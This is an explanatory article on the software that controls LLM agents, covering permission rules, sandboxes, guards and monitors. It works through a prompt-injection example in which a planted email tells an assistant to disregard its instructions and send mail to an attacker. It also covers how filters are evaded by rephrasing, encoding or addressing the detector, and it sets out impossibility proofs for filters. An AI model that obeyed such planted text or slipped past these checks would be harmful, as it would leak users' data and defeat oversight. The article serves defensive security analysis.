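# Software controllers around language models: what they can and cannot guarantee

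## What surrounds a language model, and what counts as a guarantee

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, after which it can summarise a report, translate a letter or write code. It cannot open a file, send a message or look anything up by itself. Products that do these things combine the trained model, or base model, with ordinary software that selects the text the model reads, checks its output and carries out actions on request. This software is the control layer, which engineers also call a scaffold or a harness.

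Developers cannot predict what a language model will produce for every input, and the input may include text written by strangers. The software around the model is ordinary code, which engineers can inspect, test and in some cases prove correct. Much of the work on securing these systems therefore starts from the hope that a reliable control layer can make up for an unreliable model. How far it can depends on what the control layer handles and what counts as a guarantee.

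### The agent loop

Systems that act on someone's behalf are called agents, and they work in a repeating cycle called the agent loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. Suppose the assistant has two tools, one that searches the mailbox and one that sends email. The loop runs as follows.

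1. The application sends the model a list of messages and a description of the tools. Each message carries a role label: "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the request, "assistant" for the model's own earlier outputs, "tool" for results that tools have returned.
2. The model produces text. This is either a reply for the user or a tool request, which names a tool and its arguments in a fixed format that software can parse. Here it is a request to search the mailbox for the project's name.
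3. Ordinary code reads the request and either runs the tool or declines to.
4. The code appends the result, in this case the text of the matching emails, to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats. The model's next output is a request to send an email with the manager's address and the summary as arguments, and the code sends it. The output after that is a short confirmation for the user. It contains no tool request, so the loop ends.

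The application, not the model, executes every action in this cycle. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes nearly the same five steps, with the application running the code in the third. Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the provider's servers instead of the customer's, in which case the provider's software executes the action.

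Costa and colleagues express the same point mathematically. They treat the model as a function that takes a list of messages and a list of tools and returns either a tool request or a reply. A tool is a function that takes the current state *d* of the outside world and some arguments, and returns a new state *d′* and a result. Only tools return a new state, so the model's output changes nothing outside the conversation until other code acts on it.

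So there is always a point at which code could block a call, but the developer decides whether it ever does. The simplest design that Costa and colleagues describe runs every call the model requests, as does the ready-made loop in Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)*. A developer who wants a person to approve actions has to write the loop by hand instead. Without a check at step 3, anyone who steers the model's output can use all its tools.

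### The parts of the control layer

Products differ in what they put around the loop, but the same components recur. These components differ most in what makes the decision, as shown in the last column of the table.

| Component | What it does | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Tell the model, in text placed before the user's request, how to behave | The model, which may or may not comply |
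| Input and output filters | Pass or block a text on its way into or out of the model | A fixed pattern, or another model |
| Permission rules | Allow a requested tool call, refuse it or refer it to a person | Code that compares the call with a list |
| Sandbox | Limits the files and network addresses that a running program can reach | The operating system |
| Human approval | Holds an action until a person agrees | The person |
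| Critic or retry loop | Checks a result and returns it to the model for another attempt | A test, or another model |

System instructions are only more text for the model to read, even though they look like rules. Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, that instructions influence what the model attempts but not what the surrounding program permits. The program checks its deny rules first, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow rule that allows one command therefore cannot make an exception to a broad rule that denies all commands of that kind. Developers can add their own checks, called hooks. A hook can block a call, but its approval does not override the deny rules.

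OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, distinguishes the sandbox mode, which determines what a command is technically able to do, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask. On a user's own machine, the default sandbox turns off network access and mostly confines writing to the current project folder, and the operating system enforces both limits. A user can turn off the approval prompts and keep the sandbox.

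Human approval is in one respect the safest component in the table, because a person can recognise an odd request that no rule anticipated. But it becomes less reliable the more it is used. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Both companies now let a model do some of this reviewing. In Codex a reviewer agent can take over eligible approval requests, and in one mode of Claude Code a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. This may well work better than a person who has stopped reading the prompts, but a model is again making the decision, which greatly affects what kind of guarantee anyone can give about the result.

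Critic and retry loops have more to do with competence than with safety, and the control layer has a large effect on competence. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the layer that builds the model's context, mediates its tool calls, validates its outputs and determines when to retry, escalate or stop. The paper cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The same model solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

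The arrangement is only a few years old. Costa and colleagues credit two research systems with making the agent loop popular. ReAct, from 2022, had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and fed the result of each action back to it. Toolformer, from 2023, trained a model to write calls to outside programs. Reflexion, also from 2023, had the model write a short critique of a failed attempt and read it before trying again. Commercial products followed within months, including Microsoft's Bing Chat and the plugins for ChatGPT, and agents that operate a browser came later. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and the ChatGPT Atlas browser that October. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI had given few details at the Atlas launch about how it dealt with hostile text on web pages. In July 2026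 Google released an agent that books travel and fills in forms unsupervised, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*.

### Prompt injection

In the earlier example of the assistant with the project emails, one of the emails could come from an outsider and contain a sentence telling the assistant to disregard its instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an address the outsider controls. The search at step 3 finds the outsider's email along with the others, and step 4 adds its text to the list of messages. If the model then outputs a request to send the top email to that address, and the code runs the request, the outsider receives it. The user asked for nothing unusual and may never notice.

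In prompt injection, an outsider supplies text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The harm comes from a consequential action, meaning a tool call with effects outside the conversation, such as sending an email, paying money or deleting a file. An assistant without such tools could still produce a misleading summary, but it could not take any of these actions.

The company Preamble reported the weakness privately to OpenAI in May 2022, as Rijo recounts. It became widely known that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 was supposed to translate a text but followed an order in it instead. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" because the attack resembles SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which someone types a command into a form field that expects,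 say, a user name.

In these early cases the attacker typed instructions directly to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first systematic account of indirect attacks, in which the attacker never interacts with the application directly but plants instructions in material that it will later fetch for someone else. Some routes are passive, such as a web page that a search later retrieves, and others are active, such as email. The paper describes what an attacker could achieve, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and messages that copy themselves between mailboxes. It demonstrates attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications.

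The cause is that, before each call, the software turns the agent loop's structured list of messages into one sequence of tokens, the short fragments of text on which a language model operates. That sequence includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the outsider's email and even the descriptions of the tools. David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains how this differs from the database case. A database engine processes commands and data differently, and a programmer can use a parameterised query to ensure that the engine never interprets a user's entry as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and no part of that process allows such a separation to be added. Willison had hoped in 2022 for an equivalent of the parameterised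 query, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current model designs.

The role labels are meant to supply the missing boundary. Developers mark where each message begins and who produced it, and they train models to give more weight to the system and the user than to tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether the labels govern what happens inside a model. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening and found that the style of a passage counted for far more than its label.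 Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text.

That case study used one small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where they measured the least confusion about the speaker to 70% where they measured the most. An outsider cannot control the labels, which the application adds, but can write in any style.

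People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably, which Willison (2024) objected to. In jailbreaking, the user is the adversary and tries to get a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, whereas in the email example the user is the victim. On Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's safety training. Usage in the research literature is looser. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection if the user's text imitates a more privileged role, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "prompt injection" whether the attacker is the user or a third party. The distinction is worth keeping because code can refuse the tool calls through which indirect injections usually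 do harm, but limits on tool calls do little about jailbreaks, whose harm usually lies in the text the model produces.

### What a guarantee must state

A guarantee must state a property, meaning what will or will not happen, and the assumptions it depends on. It must also specify either an adversary's powers or, where nobody is attacking, a range of inputs. A supplier's promise that an email assistant is "secure against prompt injection" leaves out these details, so a customer cannot check it. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) similarly demand that anyone who proposes a safeguard specify the rules and circumstances that the assurance covers, and keep proved guarantees separate from measured reliability and untested expectation.

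For the email assistant, the property could be that email goes only to the manager's address. The assumptions would be that every outgoing email passes through one piece of code that compares the recipient with the manager's address, that the address on file is correct, and that the agent has no other tool that can send messages out. The adversary could be anyone who can write to the mailbox, as often as they like and in any words, but who cannot alter the code or the user's request. Costa and colleagues make similar assumptions. They trust the user's messages, the system instructions and the tool descriptions. Their attacker can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of certain tool calls, but does not see the exchanges between application and model. The guarantee does not apply if an employee copies a hostile paragraph from a web page into the request, because the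 request is assumed to be trustworthy.

The assumptions behind a guarantee deserve the closest reading, because real installations often don't meet them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an article on the sandbox in Claude Code, states that sandboxing ensures "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The underlying claim, that a hijacked agent cannot read the user's secret keys or contact an attacker's server, is reasonable, but it assumes that the sandbox is running. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing or the platform does not support it, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can change a setting to make this a hard failure, and anyone who relies on the guarantee would need that setting. Even when the sandbox is running, "fully isolated" is too strong, since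 the agent can still damage whatever is inside it.

Permission rules have similar gaps. A rule that blocks a command matches the command's text, and a differently written command can often run the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program, and recommends the sandbox where the restriction has to hold. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code describes two separate paths to a user's files, through the agent's built-in file tools and through the commands it runs. A control on one path does not automatically cover the other. In both cases the rule works as written, but it does not guarantee that the program can't run or that the agent can't reach the file.

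Claims about these systems rest on either proof or measurement. A deterministic guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input, provided that the assumptions hold. For example, if the recipient check refuses every address but one, no wording of a hostile email, even a new one, can make the system send to another address. A statistical claim is a measured failure rate. If a filter for hostile instructions catches 990 of 1,000 hostile emails in a test, its 1% miss rate describes those emails and, at best, others like them.

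An attacker need not send emails like them. A static attack comes from a fixed list, while an adaptive attacker observes the defence and tries something different, so a rate measured against the list may be a poor guide to the rate against an adaptive attacker. Amer and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the expected loss. Let α be the share of uses in which an adversary is at work, σ the probability that the adversary then gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the least loss that such an output causes. If no loss is negative, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however low the filter's average error in ordinary use. As an invented example, suppose that one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks get through, and each success costs at least $100,000. The expected loss is then at least $5 per use.

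Deterministic guarantees are not always more useful than statistical claims. An assistant that never sends anything satisfies the property about recipients but is useless. Researchers therefore tend to report both the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and the task completion rate, the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes correctly. Many properties that people care about, such as whether the summary is accurate, are not defined precisely enough for a proof and can only be measured. A proof also moves some of the uncertainty into its assumptions, which may themselves need measurement. For example, finding out how often sandboxes fail to start in a given company requires data from that company.

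### Guards and monitors

The control layer can intervene at two points, and the kind of guarantee it can give depends heavily on which one it uses. A guard checks a text before anyone uses it, and passes or blocks it. A monitor checks each action just before it happens and can stop it. Amer and colleagues formally define a guard as a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns 1 for "block" or 0 for "pass". They define a monitor as a function that takes the sequence of actions so far, ending with the proposed next action, and returns 1 for "stop" or 0 for "go on". Filters on incoming text, such as a scan of each email before the model reads it, do a similar job to a guard on outputs.

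In the email example, a guard has to tell the hostile email from ordinary business email, which is also full of instructions. A colleague who writes "please forward the latest figures to the auditors" is asking for something close to what the attacker wants. The two requests differ in who is writing and what the user would want, and the wording may not reveal either. A list of suspicious phrases will catch clumsy attempts, but David C is wary of such lists because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A second language model used as the guard will handle rephrasing better, but it also reads the attacker's text. In 2022, Willison reported an example in which the hostile text included a message for the detector as well. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that filters make attacks harder, since an attacker must now deceive two systems, but hold that they cannot guarantee to prevent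 every attack. For some policies, no guard can be free of errors. Amer and colleagues prove that this is the case when a model can produce any possible text and no algorithm can decide in every case whether a text breaks the policy. For simpler policies, such as a ban on listed phrases, a guard without errors does exist.

A monitor at step 3 of the loop has an easier job. It compares the address in the request to the email tool with the manager's address, and blocks the email if they differ. It doesn't have to determine whether any message was hostile or whether the model was deceived. The same check would also catch an ordinary error, such as the model picking the wrong person from the address book. David C recommends this sort of protection when he advises designers to rely more on deterministic limits on a system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

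The monitor is effective only if it observes every action, can stop each one, and has rules written by someone that specify which actions are forbidden. Writing these rules is simple when the user names the recipient in advance. It is much harder when the user asks the assistant to reply to everyone who raised a question about the project, because the permitted addresses are then in the emails, and the attacker wrote one of them. Costa and colleagues handle such cases by labelling each piece of data with its origin and making the rules depend on the labels.

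A rule about recipients also does not restrict what the message says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant whose sequence of tool calls is fixed before it reads a calendar and emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a new action or recipient, but it can change the content of the email. In the running example, the outsider could likewise change the email to the manager so that it reports the project as on time when it is months late. A designer could add a rule that the summary must contain nothing false or confidential, but the monitor would then have to judge the text of the email before sending it, and would face the same difficulties as a guard.

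## Proofs about filters that judge text

A filter that reads text passes some hostile messages and blocks some harmless ones. Suppliers keep improving their filters, but researchers have proved that, for certain kinds of filter and policy, no amount of engineering can eliminate these mistakes.

These impossibility proofs show that no filter of a given kind can combine certain properties, under assumptions about the model, the policy or the filter. They do not apply to filters that do not meet those assumptions. The three proofs below concern what any program can decide, how much computation a filter can use, and what happens when a filter rewrites prompts instead of blocking them.

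### When an error-free guard exists

Amer and colleagues treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, with all other texts permitted. They call a guard *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output and *permissive* if it passes every permitted one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by passing everything. A guard with both properties is *exact*, which is what people usually mean by a perfect filter.

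A model is *full* if it can output any finite string of characters, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it. The theorem is that, for a full model, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm decides the policy, a programmer can use that algorithm as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. It takes a prompt and an output as input, so testing a text *w* by itself requires a prompt that could have produced *w*. Because the model is full, such a prompt exists, and a program can find it by trying prompts and random choices in a fixed order until *w* appears. The guard then classifies *w* with that prompt correctly, because it is exact. The search and the guard together therefore decide the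 policy, so an exact guard cannot exist if no algorithm can decide the policy. This holds however the guard works internally, even if it is itself a language model.

If a policy is undecidable, every guard for it gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, say 5,000, a programmer could list those texts with the correct verdicts and have the guard check the list first. The corrected guard would be exact, which is impossible. A sound guard, meaning one that blocks every forbidden text, can err only by blocking permitted texts, so it must block infinitely many of them.

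Some apparent ways out do not work. A guard may toss coins, but for an undecidable policy there is always some output on which it gives the wrong verdict with a probability of at least one half. Nor can a certification body have a program that reads the code of any guard and determines whether it is sound, if the policy forbids infinitely many texts. (Particular guards can still have proofs of soundness. The guard that blocks everything has a very short one.)

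### Banned phrases and harmful instructions

A ban on listed phrases is decidable. A simple program can read the text once, taking one step per character, and report whether any listed phrase occurs. The list can also take some account of context, for example by banning a word except where a certain other word directly follows it. A guard can therefore enforce such a policy exactly. If it passes an attacker's paraphrase of a banned phrase, it has made no error, because the policy bans only what is listed.

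People generally want to forbid text that causes harm when someone follows it. The clearest case is a model that writes computer programs under a policy that forbids any program that would delete a user's files. This policy is hard to enforce because, as Alan Turing showed in the 1930s, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Take any program *P*, and build a new one that first runs *P* without touching any files and then, if *P* stops, deletes the files. The new program violates the policy exactly when *P* stops. A perfect detector of file-deleting programs could therefore determine, for any program, whether it stops, which is impossible.

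The same reasoning works for almost any property of what programs do. In 1953 H. G. Rice proved that no algorithm can decide a property of the results that programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. Amer and colleagues restate Rice's theorem for the actions that a program performs, since a program can delete files and never return a result. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had already applied the theorem to language models, showing that no filter on inputs or outputs can reliably detect every description of a program whose behaviour the policy forbids. Amer and colleagues credit that paper with half of the decidability theorem for that class of policies. Fred Cohen showed a similar limit in computer security in the 1980s when he proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus, though people still install antivirus software.

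The case is less clear for instructions to a reader. Amer and colleagues prove the corresponding result for an idealised recipient that can receive any program as a message and carry it out exactly, with unlimited time and memory. For that recipient, the set of messages that lead to a harmful action is undecidable. No person is like this, and the paper states that the result is not a theorem about persuasion. It also warns that an agent that reads documents does not automatically meet these conditions. The theorem therefore gives a reason to doubt any claim of a perfect filter for harmful instructions in general, but it does not establish that "emails that would hijack this assistant" is an undecidable policy.

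Some policies about meaning are decidable. An algorithm can pick out the false statements of arithmetic if they involve only addition, though no algorithm can do this for ordinary arithmetic, which also includes multiplication. Restricting programs can help too. If every program the model writes must stop within a number of steps that a guard can calculate from its text, the guard can run the program in isolation and observe what it does. A developer who controls the format of the model's output can sometimes use such restrictions, provided that the format limits what the programs can compute.

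### Texts of limited length

Amer and colleagues state explicitly that the theorem does not apply directly to real models, which stop at some maximum length and so are not full. A model with a length limit has only finitely many possible outputs, and a finite set is always decidable because a table could in principle list every output with its verdict. An exact guard therefore exists for every length limit.

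Although a correct guard exists for each length limit, no algorithm can take a length limit and produce that guard if the policy is undecidable. The table is also too large to build in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> possible outputs of exactly 100 tokens. The theorem does not rule out a much shorter method for a particular system and policy, nor does it show that an exact guard must require a lot of computation.

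The result also implies nothing about average error rates. Some finite set of texts covers 99.9% of a model's outputs in ordinary use, by probability. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else would be sound. It would block infinitely many permitted texts, but it would block a permitted output in fewer than one use in 1,000. However, someone would have to supply the correct verdict for every text in the set, and no single procedure can do this for all texts if the policy is undecidable.

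Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they prove a separate result for outputs of limited length. They assume that if a text is forbidden, any encoded version that the user can decode is forbidden too. They also assume that the model can apply any encoding the user describes, and that the filter does not know which codes the user can reverse. If a policy permits one text and forbids another, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, and the user may know how to reverse it. The permitted text must then count as forbidden, which is a contradiction. The policy must therefore forbid either everything or nothing.

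This does not conflict with the exact guards that exist for outputs of limited length. As Amer and colleagues explain, their policies are fixed sets of texts, whereas the policy here depends on what the recipient can decode. This premise is so strict that a filter would have to block "see you on Tuesday", because two people could have agreed that the phrase stands for something dangerous. Few organisations would write such a policy. Even without that premise, a filter that sees only the output cannot exclude coded content when the model can encode it and the recipient wants it to. The model may not be able to, since models make mistakes when they apply complicated rules to text, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model with a code interpreter can avoid these mistakes.

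The paper mentions that a system can get around the decidability theorem by allowing only outputs from a list approved in advance. This prevents unexpected outputs but removes most of the model's usefulness. The paper also points out that even if the filter judges every text correctly, a user can request several harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. The theorem does not address this problem because it concerns one output at a time.

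### Filters that are cheaper than the model

An exact filter is useless if it takes too long to reach a verdict, so *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines what a filter can achieve in limited computing time. A revised version appeared at a machine learning conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026).

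Their main result concerns filters that examine a prompt before the model receives it. Developers may query the model without limit while building the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's internal parameters, or weights, once it is in service. The filter must pass nearly all prompts from an innocent source, such as honest users, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. These innocent prompts must have high entropy, meaning that they are too varied for a short list to cover.

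The theorem is that for any such source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell them from the innocent ones. Such a filter can do only marginally better than guessing, so it must either let the adversarial prompts through or block innocent prompts at almost the same rate.

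The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a fixed, large amount of computation to solve, and extra processors do not shorten the wait. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. It relies on a long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Ball and colleagues base their confidence on decades of experience with the calculation, and note that other researchers have built puzzles from different mathematical problems. In the proof, the puzzle hides something in the prompt that the model has enough time to uncover and the filter does not.

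"Much faster" here means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than *t*<sup>ε</sup>, where *t* is the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take well under a million steps. It would not necessarily cover a filter that uses a tenth or even a hundredth as much computation as the model. The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the numbers grow and gives no figure for any particular product.

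Ball and colleagues observe that commercial filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would add delay and cost. Their example is Llama Guard 4, which has around 12 billion parameters, protecting far larger models such as GPT-5. They conclude that filtering needs computational resources comparable to the model's. This conclusion points in the right direction, but the theorem leaves a wide gap between *t*<sup>ε</sup> and *t*, and many real filters probably fall within it.

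The theorem also states only that such models exist. The proof modifies an ordinary model so that it behaves like the original on nearly all innocent prompts and differently on the adversarial ones. The 2025 version says that the modified model may behave in a contrived way. Nobody has shown that GPT-5, or any other model in use, is a model of this kind. The 2026 version argues that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is correct for a supplier that offers one filter for all models, or for a regulator that wants to require one. The theorem does not settle whether a filter can work for a company that runs a single known model. Ball and colleagues also cite the theft of over $60 million in 2016 from contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that had once looked artificial. This is a fair warning that contrived flaws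 can matter in practice, but it is not evidence about language models.

The result therefore means that no supplier can prove, without looking inside the model, that a filter using far less compute than the model will catch every harmful prompt for whatever model a customer connects to it. The underlying problem plausibly extends well beyond the theorem, because a filter cannot reliably judge a text whose meaning only the model can work out. A developer can respond by giving the filter more compute, giving it access to the model's weights, or restricting what users can enter. An application that offers a menu of 20 requests lies outside the theorem, because its innocent prompts are not varied enough. If the filter becomes as capable as the model, the developer needs some reason to trust the filter more than the model, a difficulty that Ball and colleagues raise.

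Ball and colleagues prove a related theorem for filters on outputs. It is stronger in one respect, because it covers even filters that run for longer than the model. But it measures harm by a standard that is unavailable to both the model and the filter, and that they choose to make the proof work. The standard represents harm that only becomes visible later, as when a long business plan quietly excludes certain customers. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harmful output is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a rule such as "the email must not contain an account number", at least when the number appears in plain digits.

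### Filters that rewrite the prompt

Some filters change a prompt instead of blocking it. They might delete a suspicious sentence or rephrase a request before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on such rewriters. They assign each prompt *x* a risk score *f*(*x*), and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. A rewriter *D* turns each prompt *x* into another prompt *D*(*x*). One would like it to have three properties:

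- it is continuous, so that very similar prompts receive very similar rewrites;
- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged;
- it is complete, meaning that every rewritten prompt is safe.

The theorem is that no rewriter can have all three properties if the risk score is continuous, the space of prompts is connected (it does not fall into separate pieces), and some prompts are safe and others unsafe.

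A one-dimensional example shows most of the argument. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, let the risk of each prompt equal its position, and let the threshold be 0.5. The rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged, so it sends 0.4 to 0.4, 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.499 to 0.499. These prompts and their rewrites both approach 0.5, so a continuous rewriter must send 0.5 to 0.5. The risk of that output is at the threshold, not below it, so the rewriter is not complete.

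Each rewriter in the table has two of the three properties. The last two are counterexamples from Bhatt and colleagues, with the constant set here to 0.2, and the first is added for comparison.

| Rewriter | 0.3 becomes | 0.5 becomes | 0.8 becomes | Missing property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps *x* below 0.5, otherwise gives 1 − *x* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Complete |
| Keeps *x* below 0.5, otherwise gives 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | Continuous |
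| Always gives 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Leaves safe prompts unchanged |

The rewriter in the first row fails only on the borderline prompt, which it leaves unchanged. It makes every prompt above 0.5 safe, including the very risky prompt 0.8. If the policy counted a risk of exactly 0.5 as acceptable, this rewriter would satisfy every requirement. Bhatt and colleagues concede that the theorem is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is benign, such as a polite refusal.

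The general proof follows the same steps. A continuous rewriter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave unchanged any prompt that safe prompts come arbitrarily close to. In a connected space with both safe and unsafe prompts, at least one such prompt is not itself safe, and its risk equals the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. They also show that a similar limit holds if the rewriter may reword safe prompts but must keep their risk scores the same.

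There are two stronger versions. If the risk score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and the rewriter stretches distances by at most a factor of *K*, then a prompt at distance *d* from the unchanged borderline prompt has a risk of at least 0.5 − *LKd* after rewriting. In the first row of the table, *L* and *K* are both 1, and the prompt 0.6 ends up at 0.4, exactly the bound. So prompts near the border stay near it, though they may land on the safe side.

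The other version is more worrying, because it leaves a whole region of prompts unsafe. It applies only where risk rises more steeply in some direction than the rewriter can lower it, which does not happen in the one-dimensional example. Bhatt and colleagues tested it on a grid of risk scores they had measured for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They predicted that three cells would stay unsafe under one smooth rewriter, and all three did, along with 65 others. But they had designed this rewriter to move prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which risk falls, which nobody would do to protect a product. On the same grid, a rewriter that could jump far enough left no cell above the threshold.

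### Continuity and real text

Prompts are made of separate symbols, so there is no prompt halfway between "send" and "delete". If we treat each text as an isolated point, every rewriter is continuous, but the space is not connected, so the theorem does not apply. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give the smallest example, which has only two prompts, one at risk 0 and the other at risk 1. A rewriter that maps both to the safe prompt has all three properties.

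They reply that one can always fill the gaps between prompts. Given risk scores for finitely many prompts, a standard theorem provides a continuous function on a connected space that agrees with all of them, and the trilemma holds for that function. This is true, but the borderline point that the rewriter fails to repair may lie in one of the gaps. Suppose the only real prompts are at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. The rewriter in the first row of the table makes all ten safe and doesn't change the ones that were already safe. It still fails at 0.5, but there is no prompt there for an attacker to send.

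It is also doubtful that a good rewriter should be continuous, because "forward the figures" and "do not forward the figures" are nearly the same string but call for different treatment. Measuring similarity by meaning instead of spelling would make continuity more reasonable, but someone would then have to show that real prompts fill the space closely enough for the theorem to matter.

Bhatt and colleagues anticipate the objection with a version for finite sets of prompts, which needs no notion of continuity. A rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. If it turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *s*, then both *u* and *s* come out as *s*, because it leaves *s* unchanged. A rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and keeps different prompts different therefore cannot make any unsafe prompt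 safe.

This version certainly applies to text, but it is much less alarming. When a rewriter deletes a sentence that an outsider planted in an email, the result is the same as if the sentence had never been there, as intended. Bhatt and colleagues agree that such a defence works by merging prompts. Any software that records or investigates attacks therefore has to examine the original prompt before the rewriter changes it.

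A filter that refuses a prompt escapes the trilemma, because a refusal is a sudden change and does not preserve the prompt. Bhatt and colleagues list many other defences that their theorem does not cover:

- training the model to behave safely, or changing its architecture
- blocklists and classifiers that make a yes-or-no decision
- filters on outputs
- combinations of several defences, and systems whose thresholds adapt
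- review by a person.

The list covers most of the control layer. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which includes classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences that share the rewriter's structure. The proof supports only the narrower statement in the list.

### What this means for the email assistant

Suppose the company behind the email assistant wants a filter that stops every message that would hijack the assistant and passes all others. The decidability theorem does not prove this impossible, because emails have a maximum length and nobody has shown that this policy is undecidable. The theorem does rule out a general method for building a perfect filter for any policy and texts of any length. It is more directly relevant if the assistant also writes or runs programs, because the company might then want to forbid programs based on what they do.

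The cost theorem means the company should not believe a supplier who promises, without having examined the model's internals, that a small filter will catch every hostile email for any model. The filter may still perform well with the model the company uses, but only tests can show how well. None of the three results provides an error rate, so none can replace such tests.

The trilemma applies only if the company cleans emails by rewriting them gradually. If the company instead withholds suspicious emails altogether, the theorem does not apply, but the company will sometimes withhold a genuine email. Glukhov and colleagues' argument about coded content applies when the attacker receives the output. For example, a hijacked assistant could disguise confidential figures in an innocent-looking message to an outsider, and a guard that reads the message might not detect them.

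None of these results apply to the check on the recipient's address. Whether an address equals the manager's is decidable, the comparison takes almost no computation however large the model is, and the check stops the email instead of rewriting it. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists for rules of this kind, provided it sees and can stop every action.

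## Proofs about controllers that limit actions

A controller that checks actions when an agent requests them has an easier task than a filter, which has to judge a text before anyone acts on it. For some rules, such a controller can be right every time, and researchers have proved which rules these are. They have also designed agents around this kind of control, so that a hostile email can enter the system without gaining control of its tools.

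### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied monitors long before language models existed. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers the class of mechanisms that observe a running program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections belong to this class. These mechanisms can base their decisions only on what the program has done and is about to do, not on what it will do later or would have done with different data.

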